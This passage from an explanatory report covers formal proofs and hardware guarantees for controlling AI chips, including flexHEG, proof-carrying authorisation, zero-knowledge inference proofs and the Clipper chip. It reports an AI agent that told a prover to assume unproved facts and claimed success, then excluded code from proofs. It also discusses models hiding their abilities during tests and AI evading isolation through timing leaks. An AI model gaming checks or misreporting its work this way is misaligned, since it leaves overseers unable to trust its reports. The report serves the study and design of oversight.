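Large projects were still difficult for the AI models of mid-2026. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 software projects with specifications already written, and asked them to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, finished 27 within the 90-minute limit. It proved 87% of the individual specifications, but the rest often depended on facts about the whole project that it had failed to discover. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since, so the figure of 27 is probably out of date.

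In a few cases an agent replaced an efficient method with a slower one that was easier to prove correct. If chips required proofs, developers would have a reason to do the same. For AI, the extra computing time could become a significant expense.

### Correct proofs of the wrong thing

The clearest example of the saving in labour comes from Tobias Philipp of the German security firm secunet. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), he describes having AI agents write encryption and networking software along with proofs about it, while he gave general directions and reviewed the results. The proofs established 49,280 separate facts. He spent about six hours supervising the work on one encryption method, FrodoKEM, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for something comparable. Philipp estimated that supervision took 20 to 40 times less work than verification by hand, though he cautioned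 that this rests on a single comparison.

Every proof passed, yet some of the software was wrong:

| What the agent did | Why the prover accepted it | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Packed data in FrodoKEM in a way that suited only the smallest version | The proofs covered crashes and memory errors, not whether the output was right | Standard test data for the larger versions |
| Put two inputs in the wrong order when making keys for SSH, a system for logging in to remote computers | Nobody had specified the order | An independent SSH program, which could not exchange messages with it |
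| Told the prover to assume facts that it had failed to prove, and reported success | The prover accepts whatever it is told to assume | Human review |

A chip could prevent the last of these mistakes by refusing any proof that relies on assumptions outside an approved list. Ye and colleagues used such a list in their tests. The agent's other two mistakes are harder to prevent because the proofs were valid but left out things they should have covered. When Philipp forbade the agent to add assumptions, it began excluding parts of the code from the proof instead. He could not ban that outright because some code has to be excluded.

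Ye and colleagues built a tool that catches certain bad specifications. It lets an agent submit a proof that no program could satisfy a specification, or that two specifications contradict each other. Such proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. But the tool cannot detect when a consistent specification differs from what its author meant.

Mathematicians have a similar problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, warned readers to run some tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and noted that in many cases nobody had yet done so systematically. Mathematicians do at least usually agree on what a theorem should state, and can write Fermat's Last Theorem in one line, but there is no comparable statement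 of what it means for an AI to be safe.

### Stating what an AI must not do

Making proofs easy to produce therefore solves only part of the problem, because someone must also specify what to prove. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted people to keep control of the specifications, with AI helping to check that nothing was missing. They acknowledged that nobody can yet formalise "don't drive humanity extinct", and suggested starting with easier rules. One is that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Others would make an AI program stop working after a certain date or outside a certain place.

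These easier rules are worth having, but they mostly concern computers and chips. The rules that matter most for dangerous AI concern its effects on people, and here Dickson's critique is strongest. He set out five limits:

- A proof applies to a mathematical model, and the real world can differ from it.
- The threats that worry people most are too complicated to model.
- Even with a good model, nobody could measure the starting conditions in enough detail.
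- AI will not remove these obstacles until it is superintelligent, when it will be too late.
- A proof about a physical machine is useful only with intensive inspection of that machine.

The lander that took NASA's Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021 illustrates the first limit. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make its software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cited an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80%.

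For the second, he took the rule that a DNA synthesis machine must never produce anything harmful. He argued that somebody would have to simulate a new virus inside a human body for years to predict exactly what it would do. In 2022 a leading research group simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

One reader found the critique somewhat reasonable against Tegmark and Omohundro's more extreme claims, but unfair to a related 2024 proposal by David Dalrymple and colleagues, which Dickson also criticised. The examples in that proposal include a narrower rule, that a DNA synthesis machine provably cannot make certain pathogens. This rule is more realistic because a machine can compare each order with a list of known pathogens, and a proof could establish that it always does. But the list would not protect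 against a virus that an AI has just invented, which was the danger in the terrorism example.

In his own reply, Omohundro made the more ambitious claim that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary life, and that engineers have formal models built on it. Other readers disputed whether anyone could work out even how water freezes from the basic laws without first looking at experiments. This matters because complete laws do not help much if nobody can calculate what follows from them. One of these readers defended Omohundro's account of physics but still thought that formal verification would probably fail.

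An older objection is that a proof based on today's physics could lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raised this in a passage quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). It seems a minor problem compared with the difficulty of the calculations.

### Harm to systems outside the proof

Another participant in the discussion showed that harm is difficult to specify even when only software is involved. He accepted that a program could carry a proof about itself, for example that it never runs two motors against each other. He then imagined an old database server on the internet with an undiscovered fault, which a particular series of ordinary requests triggers.

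To prove that a program will never send those requests, its supplier would need an exact description of that server and of every other system the program might reach. The specification would have to rule out every kind of indirect damage, including kinds that nobody has thought of. It is easy to prove that a program communicates with nothing, but few people would want to use such a program.

Elsewhere in the same discussion, Omohundro described a different goal, which is to rebuild the world's infrastructure so that attacks on it provably fail. The database's supplier would prove that no series of requests can break it, and nobody would have to prove that every other program is friendly. This task is much more realistic because the supplier knows its own product, and the 123 libraries that Claude examined show that AI can already do part of it. Omohundro conceded that older systems would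 remain vulnerable during the change, possibly with great hardship and loss of life.

Protecting the targets also reduces the need to control the chips, since an attack that cannot succeed does little harm wherever it comes from. But this approach works only for things that people can redesign. Nobody can redesign the human body to be provably immune to new viruses, or make voters provably resistant to persuasion.

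### Proofs about neural networks

Even with a good specification, somebody would have to prove that an AI system meets it. Today's leading systems are neural networks, and the main obstacle is the number of cases the proof would have to cover. Rice's theorem matters less here, because a network turns an input into an output in a fixed number of steps and so always stops.

In a common type of network, each unit adds up its inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. Once we know which units are passing on 0, simple algebra describes how the network's output depends on its input. But 300 such units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of zero and positive outputs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a proof has to rule out enormous groups of combinations at once.

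In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved safety properties of small neural networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. For most of the 45 networks, they proved that the network never outputs an all-clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This rule was easy to state because each network has only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. A large language model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. Its input is text, and nobody has a formula that identifies requests for help with a weapon.

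In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried to prove how accurate some tiny transformers were, the type of network behind language models. These transformers only picked the largest of a few numbers. Testing every possible input gives a network's exact accuracy, but each number added to the list multiplies the inputs to test. The researchers found shorter proofs by studying how the network worked, although these guaranteed a lower accuracy than the network really had. Gross and Agrawal later worked on the project that verified the 123 libraries, where people had designed the code and Claude could get much further with the proofs.

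Tegmark and Omohundro hoped to avoid such proofs by getting rid of the network. They argued that neural networks are powerful because they learn well, and that once a network has learned a good method, ordinary code could carry it out just as efficiently. They proposed two ways to get the code:

- An AI writes down what it knows as a program, much as a physicist writes down the law for a falling ball.
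- A second AI examines the first one's network and extracts the method. This builds on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally.

They warned that the first might need an AI as capable as a human, which would come too late to keep such an AI under control. For the second, they suggested practising on problems with known answers, such as training a network to sort lists and then trying to recover the sorting method from its weights.

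Unlike sorting, writing a sympathetic letter may have no short, exact method. If that ability depends on millions of small facts and habits, a faithful translation of the network might be as large and messy as the network itself, and no easier to prove things about. Tegmark and Omohundro gave no strong reason to expect otherwise, which makes this the weakest step in their argument.

The specification would also have to cover a neural network's weights, not just the program that runs them. Otherwise, a supplier could get round the rule by writing an ordinary program that runs any neural network and treats the weights as data. Proving that this program stays within its memory and finishes on time would be easy, because it does the same multiplications whatever the weights are, but the proof would establish nothing about how the network behaves.

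Tegmark and Omohundro had a more practical suggestion for networks that nobody can prove safe. An untrusted AI proposes a design or an action with a proof that the proposal meets a stated rule, and a trusted machine checks the proof before the proposal is carried out. This would work well for software or the settings of a power plant, where engineers can write exact rules. But somebody has to run the untrusted AI, and under the strict version of the plan GPUs could not run it. The scheme fits better if the checks are in the machines that act on the world and the GPUs are unrestricted.

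### Training a network that nobody has proved safe

McCluskey noticed a related conflict. The plan relies on neural networks to discover new methods, but training a network means running it repeatedly before anyone has proved anything about it. Nobody could train new AI on powerful GPUs that run only proved programs. Exempting training would leave the same loophole as with model certificates, because an owner could label any job as training.

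McCluskey's proposed solution is for the supplier to prove that, whatever the network learns, no information about it can leave the training run except through the process that checks its safety. This is a rule about where data may go, so it is far easier to state than a rule about good behaviour. It would still be hard to enforce against a very capable AI, which might leak information through the timing of its operations or the power it uses. Philipp found that proofs about what a program computes cannot detect leaks through timing, and had to test for them separately.

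This isolation would prevent developers from experimenting with a network to find out why it failed to get its proof. McCluskey thought the paper understated this drawback. He guessed that if insurers demanded proofs of safety for advanced GPUs, AI progress would pause for one to ten years. He did not know whether the pause would end because somebody found the proofs or because governments could no longer enforce the rule.

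He still gave the strategy about a 50% chance of significantly reducing the risk from AI if the whole world agreed to require it, but he found it hard to see how that agreement would be reached. Another reader pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own hardware in a hidden place, where no standard could be enforced. Omohundro called this problem "potentially huge". The safe future he has in mind requires every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the years before it exists to be the most dangerous.

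## Rules, licences and proofs checked by one device

Nobody can prove today's leading AI models safe, so a chip that ran only programs with such a proof would have to refuse them. A less demanding design would let a chip run any program but check narrower facts, such as how much computing a training run has used or whether an auditor has approved the model. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues call this design a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). It grew out of David Dalrymple's idea for chips that would enforce internationally agreed rules without reporting anything to anyone.

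### A second processor beside the AI chip

FlexHEG adds a guarantee processor and a sealed enclosure to an AI chip. The guarantee processor is a small computer that sits between the chip and everything outside it. It can read, encrypt and sign the data and instructions that pass in either direction, and it can stop the chip from working. The enclosure surrounds both the chip and the guarantee processor. If someone tries to open it, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the device's secret keys and, in some versions, permanently disables the chip.

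Suppose the rules forbid training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP unless it has passed a safety test. The guarantee processor counts the operations during training. When the count reaches the limit, it checks for a signed test result and blocks the chip if there is none. The developer's data and weights never have to leave the enclosure unencrypted. A regulator who wants confirmation receives only a signed statement, for example that training used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

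In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) favour building the guarantee processor into the network card that connects AI chips to the rest of the data centre. Firms other than the chip's designer can make these cards, so work could start without a new chip. Encrypting the traffic to the wider network would take the equivalent of about 0.5% of an H100's computing power.

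The enclosure is a harder problem because it has to let heat out, up to 1,200 watts from a recent AI chip, without letting a probe in. Petrie and Aarne, like Ansari, think a government could probably defeat today's best protection, so inspectors would still have to look for damage.

Rival governments would also have to trust the factory. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest publishing the design and closely examining a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors examined one device in 1,000 and an attacker had altered 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 63%. Alternatively, two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for the device, which would lock whenever the processors disagreed.

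### Counting operations across many chips

Thousands of chips share the work of a large training run, so no single chip can tell how large the run is. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processors keep a shared count:

1. Each processor starts with a new session number and a count of zero, and raises the count as its chip works.
2. When the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches a list of every session that could have contributed to the data, with each session's count.
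3. The receiving processor adds any new sessions to its own list. Where it already has a session, it keeps the higher count.
4. The sum of the list is the number of operations that could have contributed to the result.

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips kept only a running total, B would return 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 a second time. The list counts each chip separately, with 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, so the total is correctly 3,000. For a million chips, the list takes about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that such chips exchange.

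A developer might try to reset the count by saving a half-trained model and later loading it as if it were training data. To prevent this, the processor could accept large files from outside only if an auditor has signed their hashes, or only after a delay. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in stages would take at least 30 months.

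A developer could also get around the count by training several models separately, each under the limit, and combining them into one system that sends each question to the most suitable model. Petrie and colleagues expect that keeping the parts small would restrict how capable the whole could become, but they offer this as an intuition. A cautious regulator would set the limit lower to allow for such systems.

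### Changing the rules

Rules about AI go out of date quickly, so the device must be able to accept new ones, though not from its owner alone. Each device stores the public keys of several approvers. These would probably be major governments or groups of governments. The device hashes a proposed update, checks the signatures, and installs the update only if enough different approvers have validly signed it. An update can also change who the approvers are or how many must sign.

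In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, every approver must sign. This protects each of them from the others, who might otherwise pass a rule that slows down a type of chip that one country depends on. But it also means the government least worried about AI decides how strict the rules can be.

Owners could avoid a stricter rule by not installing it. Each set of rules therefore expires, perhaps after three months, and the chip then stops unless it has a newer set. But this would let a single approver stop every chip in the world by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie propose letting a smaller number of approvers extend the old rules. As with shared licensing keys, the more signatures an extension needs, the fewer governments it takes to block it. But if one signature is enough, a government could publicly agree to a stricter rule and then secretly extend the old one for its own data centres.

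One remedy for secret extensions is to keep each approver's signing key inside a flexHEG device that numbers its signatures and will not sign two conflicting updates. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to later research. Until those are worked out, a group of three approvers would probably do best to require two signatures, because no government could then abuse the arrangement without a second one.

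Dalrymple's original design also included rules about future rules, such as a permanent ban on making chips report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably not feasible in early versions. Somebody would have to define "reporting to the authorities" formally, then write firmware that enforced the ban correctly from the start, since nobody could change it later.

A simpler protection for owners would be a baseline, which is a fixed set of uses that the chip always allows, even after its rules have expired. It might include any work on a small, isolated group of chips, or running one particular model that the approvers consider safe. A baseline has the same weakness as a permanent ban, because if the baseline had a loophole, nobody could force owners to accept a correction.

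### Rules for everyone and licences for one owner

A rule of this kind applies equally to every owner. Petrie and colleagues contrast it with "discretionary" mechanisms, which let an authority treat one device or owner differently from the rest. The offline licence is the main example. Another is a chip that works only if it gets a quick reply from a trusted server nearby, since whoever runs the server can choose not to reply.

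Discretion is useful because much of what matters happens outside the chip. A government could refuse to renew a company's licence for lying to an inspector, which no guarantee processor could detect. But it could use the same power against a company that had criticised it.

Rules are harder to abuse in this way, mainly because several governments have to sign them. Approvers could still agree on a "general" rule that lists one company's chips by serial number, much as a firm could write a theorem that only its own program satisfies. A device can also combine rules with licences, for example by letting anyone train a model below a certain size but requiring a licence above it.

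Alternatively, the device could enforce nothing and only report what its chip has done, leaving governments to punish violations. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival powers to compare this with automatic enforcement. Keeping an agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning an AI race is worth *W*, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. An unrestrained race ends in catastrophe with probability *c*. If it does not, the side that broke the agreement first wins with probability *p*. Breaking the agreement pays only if

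*W* × (1 − *c*) × *p* > 1.

If *W* is 1.5 and *c* is 10%, breaking the agreement is worthwhile only if *p* is above about 74%. If *W* is 2, the threshold falls to about 56%.

Automatic enforcement might make an agreement less stable by raising *p*. A country that had secretly learned to disable its guarantee processors could race ahead while the rules still restricted its rivals' chips. If the devices only reported, the rivals could respond as soon as they detected the violation. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement based on reports would probably last longer, provided the reports are reliable. The danger of leaving only the honest side bound by the rules does not depend on the values of *W* and *c*, which are guesses.

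### Signed statements as premises of a proof

A device that accepts rules, licences and measurements needs a way to combine them into one decision. *Proof-Carrying Authentication* (Appel and Felten, 1999) described a general method long before flexHEG. A person who wants access to something submits a proof that the request satisfies the owner's policy, using signed statements as premises. The method later became known as proof-carrying authorisation.

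Most of the reasoning relies on two definitions. A key *belongs* to someone if we may treat whatever it signs as something that person says. Someone *controls* a statement if we may accept it as true once they say it.

In an invented example, a developer wants to continue training run 7, which has paused for a safety evaluation. The device's policy has three parts:

- P1: If a run has passed its evaluation and its size is below 10²⁶ FLOP, it may continue.
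- P2: Key K belongs to the auditor.
- P3: The auditor controls the statement that a run has passed.

The developer sends the auditor's signed statement and this proof:

| Step | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Key K signed "run 7 has passed" | The device checks the signature |
| 2 | The auditor says that run 7 has passed | Step 1 and P2 |
| 3 | Run 7 has passed | Step 2 and P3 |
| 4 | The size of run 7 is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | The device's own count |
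| 5 | The size of run 7 is below 10²⁶ FLOP | Step 4 and arithmetic |
| 6 | Run 7 may continue | Steps 3 and 5, and P1 |

If anyone but the auditor had signed the statement, the developer could not justify step 2. If the count had reached 2 × 10²⁶, step 5 would be false. The policy could also require that the training program never send the weights outside the data centre. The developer would then attach a proof about the program's code, as in Necula and Lee's method, and that part would need no signature.

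Appel and Felten left the search for a proof to the person making the request because their logic is too expressive for any procedure to find every proof. Users can define new concepts in it, so an organisation with its own kind of certificate can prove things to a server that has never handled that kind before. The server needs only the basic logic, whose rules, excluding those for arithmetic, took up 46 lines. The core of the checker had 1,540 lines.

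The method also handles expiry and revocation. The auditor can sign "until 1 March, run 7 has passed", and the proof then also needs the current date as a premise. Or the auditor can sign "run 7 has passed unless I have revoked this" and regularly publish a short-lived list of everything revoked. To use the statement, the developer has to prove that it is not on a current list. An owner therefore can't avoid a revocation by keeping the list away from the device, though they could with Secure Boot's forbidden list.

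But the proof is only as reliable as its premises. If the auditor was careless or took a bribe, a premise may be false, yet every step of the proof is still valid and the run continues.

Grey, a system at Carnegie Mellon University, put the method into daily use. Its core used proof-carrying authorisation (Vega, 2009, *Smart Phones*, lecture slides). People carried their permissions on smartphones and could pass them on when someone needed to get into a room. *Device-enabled authorization in the grey system* (Bauer, Garriss and colleagues, 2005) describes fitting it to more than 65 doors on two floors. According to Bauer's talk *Grey*, about 30 people used it every day to open offices and log in to computers, and it met their needs better than physical keys did. An earlier study of the trial, *Lessons learned from the deployment of a smartphone-based access-control system* (Bauer, Cranor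 and colleagues, 2007), also reports failures and misunderstandings among users. Grey shows that ordinary people can use such a system without doing any logic themselves, but colleagues who share an office have little reason to attack it.

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying the same mixture to AI systems' answers. For example, an AI system that calculates someone's tax would attach a proof that the result follows from signed documents and the published tax rules. A separate program would check the proof before anyone acted on the answer. Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax, self-driving cars and online recommendations. They treat the truthfulness of the documents and the correctness of the published rules as separate problems.

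### Attestation and re-running samples

In the example, the device takes the size of run 7 from its own count. A foreign government or a customer has no such direct access and needs evidence of what the chip did. Remote attestation is the cheapest kind:

1. As the device starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it, and stores the hashes where later software cannot change them.
2. The outsider sends a random number, so that the device cannot reuse an old report.
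3. The device signs the hashes and the random number with a secret key that the manufacturer put in the hardware.
4. The outsider checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate for the key, then compares the hashes with those of software it trusts.

To cover a whole training run, the software can then sign a record of all the code and data it loads. A company could also use such records to show that it has *not* done something. For example, if the records account for all the computing its chips could have done in a month, the chips had no time for a secret training run.

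Attestation takes very little computing, but it relies on the manufacturer and on the secrecy of the key. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from processors by physical attack, and anyone who has such a key can sign false reports. According to Petrie and Aarne, NVIDIA did not claim as of April 2025 that its version of attestation was secure against sophisticated physical tampering.

Re-running part of the AI chip's work gives evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the chip. The chip reports each operation and its result, and the guarantee processor repeats a random selection of the operations. Petrie and Aarne suggest making the processor about as fast as one of the 192 main computing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, so that it could repeat roughly 0.5% of the work.

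Even a small sample is enough to catch widespread cheating. If 1% of the reported operations are false and the processor repeats 500 of them, it will find at least one false result with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99%. If only one operation in a million is false, the chance is about 0.05%. Sampling therefore suits a rule about large training runs, because hiding one requires falsifying a lot of work, but it is a poor way to detect a single changed answer.

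An inspector can use a similar method after the fact. The device saves hashes of the chip's memory at random moments. The developer later produces the full memory contents from those moments, along with the code and data that led from one to the next, and the inspector repeats some of the steps. This is easier to build, but it reveals the developer's secrets to the inspector.

Rounding makes the comparison harder. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives a slightly different answer from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3), and AI chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time. The inspector has to either tolerate small differences, which leaves some room for cheating, or require arithmetic that always gives the same result.

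### Zero-knowledge proofs and what they cost

A cryptographic proof of computation removes the need to trust the hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes a model's weights without revealing them. For each answer, the developer then proves that the committed weights produce it. If the proof reveals nothing else about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

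These proofs turn a computation into equations between polynomials and test them at random points. Suppose someone claims that (*x* + 1)(*x* + 2) equals *x*² + 4*x* + 2. At *x* = 5 the left side is 42 and the right side is 47, so the claim is false. The two sides agree only at *x* = 0, so a number picked at random from a huge range would almost certainly expose the error. A similar test can cover billions of multiplications at once, so checking takes far less work than the original computation.

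Producing the proof takes the most computation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves the output of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, and compares that system with earlier ones and with Anthropic's FlashProve. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) aims to prove a model's score on a test.

| System | Model | Work proved | Time to produce the proof |
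|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Up to 13 billion parameters | One use of the model | Under 15 minutes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, a small model from 2019 | One use of the model | About 22 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 13 billion parameters | 512 tokens | 131 seconds |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400.7 billion parameters, with 16.15 billion in use for each token | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds, averaged over a batch of 24 |

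A token is a word or part of a word. The times are not directly comparable, because the systems ran on different hardware and proved different things. The figure for zkLLMPoT is the sum of separate measurements of the main operations. Some published results are partly projections. *NanoZK* (2026), for example, estimates the time for a model the size of GPT-2 from complete proofs of much smaller pieces.

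Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it. A rough calculation gives a similar order of magnitude for FlashProve. A model needs about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second could ideally process about 12,000 tokens a second. FlashProve proves about 111 a second, roughly 100 times fewer. Solberg puts the cost of proving at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens.

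This overhead is low enough for occasional audits or a few very important decisions, but far too high for every chatbot conversation, because a company would need dozens of times as many chips.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so the system is meant for models whose weights are already public. Sable replaces the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic to avoid the rounding problem. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chooses the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. A company would have to serve that version to its customers, because the proof doesn't cover the original. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only one token of the reply.

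Proving a whole training run is still impractical. Liang and colleagues cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network that is tiny by current standards. Even if proving a training run took only 41 times as much computation as the training itself, a 90-day run would need another ten years of work on the same chips.

Liang and colleagues therefore prove something about the finished model instead:

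1. The auditor chooses how to score the test and what counts as a pass.
2. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights.
3. Only then does the auditor reveal the test questions.
4. The developer runs the model on them and proves its score.

The developer cannot adjust the model after seeing the questions, and the auditor never sees the weights. In the run 7 example, a proof like this could replace the auditor's signed statement that the model had passed, though somebody would still have to choose a good test.

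For the largest training runs, the practical options for now are attestation and re-running samples. A guarantee processor could use both, so that someone who stole an attestation key would still have to produce results that passed the spot checks. Cryptographic proofs are more useful for test scores and individual answers, particularly between parties who don't trust each other's hardware.

### Facts about a computation and the safety of a model

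All three methods can show that certain code ran, that a particular model gave an answer, or that training used a certain amount of computing. None of them shows that the model is safe, since a proof that a model gave an answer is valid even if the answer is harmful.

The chip may be unable to detect the purpose of a computation. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI system that searches a program for security flaws. The guarantee processor cannot determine whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

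A verified test score comes closer to evidence of safety, but a developer could train a model to hide its abilities during tests. Petrie and colleagues suggest that training records might reveal this, though they think it would be very difficult to check the records without exposing the developer's secrets. So the rules a device can apply reliably will mostly concern quantities, such as the number of operations or connected chips. For now, a rule about safety would need a signature from someone who has assessed the model.

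### Prototypes and the work still to do

As of April 2025, developers had built parts of flexHEG but not a complete device. One prototype measured an AI chip's power use in fine detail to identify what kind of work the chip was doing. The companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security were developing attested records of how a model was trained. Another project had used existing security features to test a model without showing its weights to the tester or the test questions to the developer.

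Petrie and Aarne outline a programme costing between $10 million and $100 million to build the rest: an enclosure that shows tampering, a guarantee processor with a public design, a reliable record of the chip's work, and software that checks the record against the rules. Their estimates for the separate parts add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them.

If the parts fitted existing machines easily, deployment could follow within two to four years. If chip makers had to build them into new chips, those chips would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of the work to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. Petrie and Aarne wanted devices ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. Only the faster route could have met that date, and it would still need the companies that run the data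 centres to cooperate.

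## The politics of required hardware controls: the Clipper chip and the Chip Security Act

FlexHEG and the other designs for AI chips would need manufacturers to build something few of their customers want. The US government has twice tried to get features that serve its own purposes built into commercial chips. From 1993 to 1996 it promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let investigators decrypt them. Since May 2025 Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, which is meant to reveal when exported AI chips have gone to places that US export rules forbid.

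### How the Clipper chip worked

By the early 1990s encryption was becoming cheap enough for ordinary phones, and the FBI feared that it would soon be unable to understand the calls it wiretapped. The National Security Agency designed the Clipper chip as a compromise, and the White House announced it on 16 April 1993. The chip encrypted calls with a secret method called Skipjack. Skipjack's keys were 80 bits long, compared with 56 for the government's existing standard, so an eavesdropper would have about 17 million times as many possible keys to try.

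In return, users had to accept key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of a secret key and hands it over only under agreed conditions. Every Clipper chip had a serial number and its own secret key. The government split a copy of each key into two parts and gave one to NIST and the other to an office of the Treasury Department.

Neither part was useful alone. In a simplified example, the chip's key is 1011 and the first part is a random string, 0110. To make the second part, the government compares the key and the string digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, which gives 1101. Someone who sees only 1101 learns nothing about the key, because any four-bit key could have produced it. Comparing the two parts in the same way recovers the key, 1011.

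A wiretap would work as follows:

1. The two phones agree on a temporary key for the call.
2. The caller's chip encrypts the temporary key with its own secret key and adds its serial number and a checksum (a short number for detecting errors). It encrypts all this again with a key that every Clipper chip shares, and sends the result ahead of the conversation.
3. The chip at the other end tests the checksum. If it is wrong, the chip refuses to decrypt the call.
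4. Investigators with legal authority record the call and use the shared key to read the serial number. They then ask the two agencies for their parts of that chip's secret key.
5. They combine the parts, recover the temporary key and listen to the call.

The third step was there to stop people from using Clipper's encryption while leaving out the information that investigators needed.

### Purchasing and export rules instead of a mandate

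No law required anyone to use Clipper. The government published a technical standard for it in 1994, but even federal agencies could ignore the standard. Officials hoped to spread the chip in two other ways.

One way the government promoted the Clipper chip was by buying it. AT&T put the chip in a device that encrypted calls from an ordinary phone, and the Justice Department bought thousands of these devices. Large orders would lower the price, and companies that dealt with the government would want compatible equipment.

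The other was export control. US rules treated strong encryption as a munition, so a company needed a licence to sell it abroad. In practice, it could easily export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits. The government offered quick export approval for products with Clipper, which gave a company a reason to choose the chip if it wanted to sell one strong product both at home and abroad.

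### Why Clipper failed

Civil-liberties groups, cryptographers and much of the technology industry opposed the plan. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a campaign group, collected tens of thousands of signatures against it. In a Time/CNN poll in March 1994, 80% of Americans opposed it. Critics objected that the encryption method was secret, so outsiders could not examine it, and that both agencies holding the keys belonged to the same branch of government as the investigators. Companies expected foreign customers to refuse equipment that let the US government listen in.

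A voluntary scheme was also unlikely to catch the people it was aimed at. PGP, a free encryption program without escrow, had been circulating since 1991, and a careful criminal could use that instead. The government could have prevented this only by banning other encryption, which it said it did not intend to do.

Then Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way round the escrow. The checksum was only 16 bits long, so a random string had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could test random strings on their own chip until one passed, and send it in place of the genuine information. The other chip would decrypt as usual, but investigators would find a meaningless serial number. On the device Blaze tested, finding such a string took about 42 minutes on average, too long for most phone calls but tolerable for email.

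The flaw Blaze discovered let users shut the government out. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, a US policy group that opposes the Chip Security Act, wrongly describes it as allowing unauthorised access through the back door. The group is right that only one commercial phone ever included the Clipper chip and that political support disappeared.

In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore told Congress that the administration would consider alternatives to Clipper for computer networks, including private escrow agents. Later proposals offered easier exports for software with escrow, but few companies were interested. Clipper was defunct by 1996, and in 2000 the government relaxed its export rules without getting escrow in return.

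In 1994 Congress imposed a related duty on phone companies. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act required them to make their networks possible to tap, but did not require them to decrypt what customers had encrypted themselves. Phone companies were few and already regulated, so they were easier to compel than everyone who might write encryption software. Requiring this kind of access also creates a security risk. In 2024 US officials said that hackers linked to China had broken into several phone companies and copied information that investigators had requested under court orders.

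### The Chip Security Act as introduced

Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025. Bill Foster, a Democrat and physicist, was one of its backers in the House. In a talk that month, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Foster (2025) said that he and Cotton "agree on approximately nothing". Both, however, wanted to stop smugglers from taking American AI chips to China. Foster mentioned a data centre in Singapore that NVIDIA had inspected and approved, then found empty a week or two later.

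The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) defined a chip security mechanism very broadly, as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". Its requirement was more specific. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that, before export, advanced AI chips and computers containing them be equipped to verify their location. Exporters also had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with.

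The bill also required a study of stronger measures. These included "workload verification", meaning checks on the kind of computing a chip is doing, and ways to change how a chip functions if someone has acquired it illegally. Both come close to controlling what a chip does. If Commerce decided that any additional mechanism was appropriate, it had to make it compulsory within two years.

### What changed in committee

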